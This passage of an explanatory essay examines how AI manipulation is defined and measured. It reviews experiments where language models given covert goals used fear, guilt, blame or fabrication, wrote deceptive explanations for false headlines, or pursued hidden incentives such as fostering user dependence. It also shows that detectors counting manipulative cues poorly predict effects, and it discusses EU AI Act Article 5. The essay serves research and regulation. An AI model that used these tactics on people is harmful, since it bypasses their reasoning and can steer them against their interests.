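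Consent raises similar problems. Some commenters held that influence becomes guidance, coaching or therapy when a person agrees to it beforehand. Another pointed out that a fair number of people who agree to therapy or coaching later feel that the therapist or coach manipulated them. People who agree are predicting that they will welcome the changes, and they can be wrong.

Harms describes a person who wishes on Monday that he would want to exercise on Tuesday, but does not trust an AI to rearrange his brain. Harms thinks the AI should respect his refusal, even if the distrust is unjustified and the new desire would do him good. This rule is easy to follow when the man has refused a specific procedure, but harder to apply to the cook, who agreed to a philosophy lesson and could not have known how it would change her menu.

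## Measuring manipulation in experiments with people

To find out whether a chatbot manipulates people, developers have to score real conversations, even if there is no agreed definition of manipulation. They can score what the chatbot writes, which fits definitions based on methods, or how it affects the listener, which fits definitions based on effects. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) scored both for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro, and the two scores often did not match.

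### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

Akbulut and colleagues treat manipulation as one kind of persuasion. They define rational persuasion as having transparent goals, offering relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, and letting people think these over. It succeeds only if the evidence survives their scrutiny. They define manipulation as influencing a decision by deliberately bypassing or weakening a person's capacity to reason, for example by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. This definition draws on philosophers who describe manipulation as hidden influence or as producing faulty mental states.

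Manipulation in this sense always does process harm, because it fails to respect a person's ability to deliberate. It does outcome harm only if it changes what the person believes or does in a way that is against their interests. A thatcher who invents a frightening story about tin roofs does process harm to the neighbour who hears it, even if she doesn't believe it. If she believes it and keeps a thatched roof she would have been better off replacing, the thatcher also does outcome harm.

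The researchers measured process harm and outcome harm indirectly. For process harm, they counted the replies that contained at least one of eight manipulative cues, such as exaggerating a danger or making someone feel guilty. For outcome harm, they recorded whether people changed their minds or acted. They could not ethically cause participants real harm, so they kept the stakes small.

### Nine studies in three countries

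The nine studies had 10,101 participants: 3,590 in the UK, 3,749 in the US and 2,762 in India. Each country had one study on public policy, one on finance and one on health. Participants rated their view on a scale from 0 to 100, learnt more about the topic, and rated it again. Chance decided how they learnt about it:

- **Goal and cues.** They talked to a model that had a covert goal, such as winning support for a policy, and instructions to use manipulative cues.
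- **Goal only.** They talked to a model that had a covert goal and instructions not to deceive them or invent misinformation.
- **Cards.** They talked to no AI and turned over information cards that favoured one side.

In the finance studies, participants divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one, and could then stake a small bonus on their choice. In the health studies, they chose between two fictitious supplements, one stronger but with more side effects. The policy studies ended with a petition and a request for a donation.

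The table covers participants who began on the side opposite the one the model or the cards favoured. It gives the percentage who changed sides, with odds ratios in brackets.

| Domain | Cards | Goal only | Goal and cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% (1.83) | 49% (2.10) |
| Finance | 35% | 62% (3.05) | 65% (3.44) |
| Health | 46% | 41% (0.79) | 55% (1.42) |

The odds ratio divides a group's odds of changing sides by the odds in the cards group. In finance, 327 people changed sides after talking to the model with cues and 175 did not, while in the cards group 153 changed sides and 282 did not. The odds ratio is therefore (327/175) / (153/282) ≈ 3.44.

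The effects on behaviour were smaller. In the policy studies, 34% of people signed the petition after seeing the cards, compared with 39% and 40% after talking to the two models. Donations rose from 12% to about 15%, which was not statistically significant. In finance, the share who staked their bonus rose from 52% to 60% with one model and 62% with the other. Neither model had a significant effect on behaviour in the health studies. Results in India differed from those in the UK and the US on nearly every measure, so a result from one country may not hold in another.

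### More cues without more success

Akbulut and colleagues counted cues only in the policy conversations. The model instructed to use cues did so in 30.3% of its replies, and the model given only a goal did so in 8.8%. Yet the two models changed people's minds at about the same rate, with no significant difference. The model instructed to use cues did better on one measure in finance and on both belief measures in health, but cues were not counted there, so it is unclear whether they were responsible.

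People were less likely to change their minds in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so when it blamed an outside group or cast doubt on their sources of information. These are correlations, and the researchers did not correct them for multiple comparisons. The model may have appealed to fear and guilt when someone was already resisting.

The results offer little support for the hope that developers could count cues before a model's release to predict its success at manipulation.

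The count also misses much of what the definition covers. Both models hid their goals, so neither met the transparency requirement, but more than 90% of the replies from the model with only a goal contained no cue. Selecting favourable facts is not on the list of cues, so the harbour assistant that mentions the barometer and omits the weather ship would score zero.

The cues on the list are hard to recognise too. A language model counted them and was right about 95% of the time on clear examples, but on harder cases it agreed with human raters only 57% of the time. The human ratings were not a very reliable standard either. On a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, experts' agreement was 0.15 with the language model and −0.05 with laypeople.

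The outcome measure records any change of belief or behaviour, including changes produced by legitimate persuasion, as Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. They suggest that people in the finance studies may have changed their minds more because a conversation let them engage with the technical details more deeply than cards did. If so, participants may have learned the most in finance, the domain where manipulation appeared greatest.

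The cards were also one-sided, so the odds ratios compare one kind of steering with another and do not show what people would have believed without any steering.

One model in the policy studies would therefore be more than three times as manipulative as the other if manipulation is defined by method, but about equally manipulative if it is defined by effect. Neither result is reliable, because the list of methods is incomplete and the definition by effect counts good arguments as manipulation. An extra group in which the model made the same case but announced its goal would have helped show how much of the effect depended on concealment.

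### Persuasion by facts

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, studied persuasion without trying to distinguish it from manipulation. They ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Most participants talked to one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them on one of 707 political issues, while a control group had no such conversation.

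The models followed one of eight strategies, chosen at random. Presenting facts and evidence was the most successful, moving opinion by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale. Telling the models only to be persuasive moved it by 8.3 points. Appealing to the listener's moral values did worse than that, and tailoring the conversation to the individual added less than one point.

Strategies that produced more checkable claims also tended to persuade more. The correlation was 0.76, but this estimate is very uncertain, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.99. Each additional claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points.

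An automated fact-checker rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate, but several changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. The figures below are in percentage points.

| Change | Persuasion | Share of claims that were accurate |
|---|---|---|
| A newer version of GPT-4o replaces an older one | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| A second model picks the reply most likely to persuade | +2.3 | −2.2 |
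| The model trains on conversations that persuaded people | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |
| The model has instructions to fabricate information | −0.7 (not significant) | −2.5 |

The last two rows suggest that falsehood is a by-product of trying to persuade and not what makes persuasion work. Fabrication did not increase persuasiveness, and accuracy could rise without reducing it. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that, among conversations with the same total number of claims, those with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive.

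When told to use facts, the newer GPT-4o gave listeners more true claims but also more false ones, so whether they ended up better informed depends on how one counts. With those instructions, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, 62% of them accurate. With other instructions, it made fewer than 10, 78% of them accurate. Listeners therefore heard roughly 15 true claims and 10 false ones, instead of about 8 and 2. Few people could check 25 claims during a conversation that typically lasted nine minutes.

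This influence has some features of explanation. It works through relevant information, and between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. But the experiments measured agreement and did not test understanding, and the models were instructed to support one side regardless of the evidence.

In the policy studies by Akbulut and colleagues, the model was randomly assigned to argue for or against the same policy. The groups were alike on average, so fully understanding the policy should have led them to similar views. A model that moves one group towards the policy and the other away from it cannot be bringing both closer to what they would think if they fully understood it.

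This is better described as advocacy than explanation. Courts and elections depend on advocacy, but people there usually know which side the speaker is on. In the policy studies, participants rated the model that had only a covert goal 3.7 out of 5 on average for offering a balanced and objective perspective, so many of them seem not to have noticed that it favored one side.

### Explanations for false headlines

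A more direct comparison gives people honest and deceptive explanations of the same thing. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) made this comparison with 1,192 people in the US. Each participant rated 20 statements, either news headlines or trivia, from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). An AI system then labelled each statement true or false, and the participant could revise the rating. About half the participants saw only the label, while the others also saw an explanation. Everyone received both honest and deceptive feedback.

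GPT-3, now a very old model, wrote the explanations by completing the sentences "This is TRUE because..." and "This is FALSE because..." for each statement. The researchers kept one honest and one deceptive explanation per statement. One false headline reported that Planned Parenthood had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza" for 2 April. The honest explanation said that the organisation had announced no such event. The deceptive one described a nationwide bus tour with a different name and mentioned a stop in Raleigh.

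Wrong labels alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Deceptive explanations increased these effects by another 0.32 and 0.72 points, respectively. They also changed ratings more than honest explanations did, by 0.29 points for false headlines and 0.40 for true ones, although the researchers had not preregistered that comparison.

Danry and colleagues suggest that deceptive explanations may be more novel or emotional than honest ones. A simpler possibility is that people who already lean towards the truth can shift their view further when a deceptive explanation contradicts it than when an honest one confirms it. The comparison with labels without explanations is better evidence that the explanations themselves did harm.

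People who scored well on a test of reflective thinking were not significantly better protected against deceptive explanations. Those who said they knew a lot about the topic were, if anything, more likely to believe false headlines after being given one. Belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower when the deceptive explanation had a flaw in its reasoning, so that it would not have established its conclusion even if it were true. The bus tour example has this kind of flaw, because a tour under one name does not show that an event under another name exists.

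A listener can sometimes spot such a gap in reasoning without knowing any of the facts, so looking for gaps is more useful than most of the definitions to someone who knows less than the speaker. But it doesn't protect the listener against a valid argument from false premises, and the effect of invalid reasoning was not significant for true headlines.

### Hidden incentives in everyday advice

Political issues and news headlines put people on their guard, but ordinary requests for advice may not. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people in the US and the UK ask GPT-4o a practical question, such as whether to start investing or what to do about loneliness. Before and after a conversation of five to ten exchanges, participants rated a related statement from 0 to 100. For loneliness, the statement was that AI can provide emotional or mental health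 support.

There were six conditions. In two, the model had a harmful hidden incentive, such as making a lonely user dependent on it. In another two, it had a prosocial hidden incentive, such as encouraging healthier habits. In the last two, it had no hidden incentive. The model had the participant's profile in one condition of each pair.

Ratings changed by an average of about 16 points. This average includes changes in both directions and people who talked to a model with no incentive, so it does not measure manipulation. Harmful incentives roughly doubled the odds that a participant would move towards the harmful belief, which is better evidence of manipulation. However, the models with incentives also had instructions to use manipulative tactics, so the study cannot separate the effect of the incentive from that of the instructions.

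Shen and colleagues then scored every conversation with nine measures from earlier research on detecting manipulation and unethical persuasion. Eight had no significant relation to how far people's beliefs moved. The ninth, a general rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of only 0.14. The researchers point out that a detector can be good at identifying a tactic but fail to predict its effect. This agrees with the policy studies by Akbulut and colleagues, where a large difference in cues made little difference to success.

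Language models that read the whole conversation predicted the change better, with correlations between 0.38 and 0.46, but even their predictions were poor in absolute terms. GPT-4o's predictions were off by an average of 14.3 points, compared with about 16 for a prediction that no participant would change.

The speaker's aims may be easier to identify than its methods. Two trained annotators rated 17 of the conversations, and their agreement was 0.80 on how far the model pursued a hidden incentive, 0.61 on how manipulative it was, and 0.47 on the particular tactics. The sample is small, and the models had explicit instructions to pursue their incentives, which may have made those incentives unusually obvious.

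### What European law prohibits

The European Union's AI Act combines method and effect in one rule. According to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator, Article 5(1)(a) applies only if four conditions all hold:

1. Somebody places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
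3. The objective or the effect is to materially distort people's behaviour.
4. This causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

The fourth condition separates the law from the process definition. One question in the study by Shen and colleagues came from people unsure whether to spend more time on their careers or improve their quality of life. Suppose an assistant secretly aims to get such a user to work less. It exaggerates the risks of long hours and makes her feel guilty about her family. She cuts her hours, sleeps better and is glad she made the change.

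Akbulut and colleagues would count this as manipulation, because the assistant hid its goal and appealed to her fear and guilt instead of giving her an accurate picture. The assistant caused process harm but no outcome harm. Article 5 would not prohibit it, because she neither suffered significant harm nor was likely to suffer it.

Both verdicts are reasonable for their purposes. A developer testing a model wants to know if it will use guilt to persuade people, because it may later use the same tactic for a worse goal. A ban backed by heavy fines needs a higher threshold, or it could cover a lot of ordinary advertising and health advice.

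The two can also disagree in the opposite direction. Akbulut and colleagues require the speaker to deliberately bypass a person's reason, whereas the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban applies even without an intention to manipulate. If an algorithm tested web pages on its users and selected misleading ones that cost them their savings, the law could prohibit this even if nobody planned to mislead anyone. Whether it met the process definition would depend on whether trial and error can be deliberate.

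Cases between these depend largely on what counts as significant harm. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, a law firm's summary, lists physical, psychological, financial and economic harm. Relevant factors include how severe and reversible the harm is, how vulnerable the people are, and how the effects accumulate. A sailor who misses one pleasant afternoon because the harbour assistant acted to secure a mooring fee has hardly suffered significant harm. An assistant that did the same to every fishing boat on a coast for a season might cause significant harm.

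Experiments can help with the second and third conditions, but researchers cannot expose participants to significant harm to test the fourth. The law still allows them to study the techniques. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* lists research on people's responses to subliminal or deceptive stimuli as an example of work outside the Act. In the same guidelines, the Commission expects companies that offer general-purpose chatbots to build in safeguards against harmful manipulation before release.

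The prohibition took effect in February 2025 and became enforceable that August. About a year after it took effect, another article in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* series reported that no authority had yet announced any action under Article 5.
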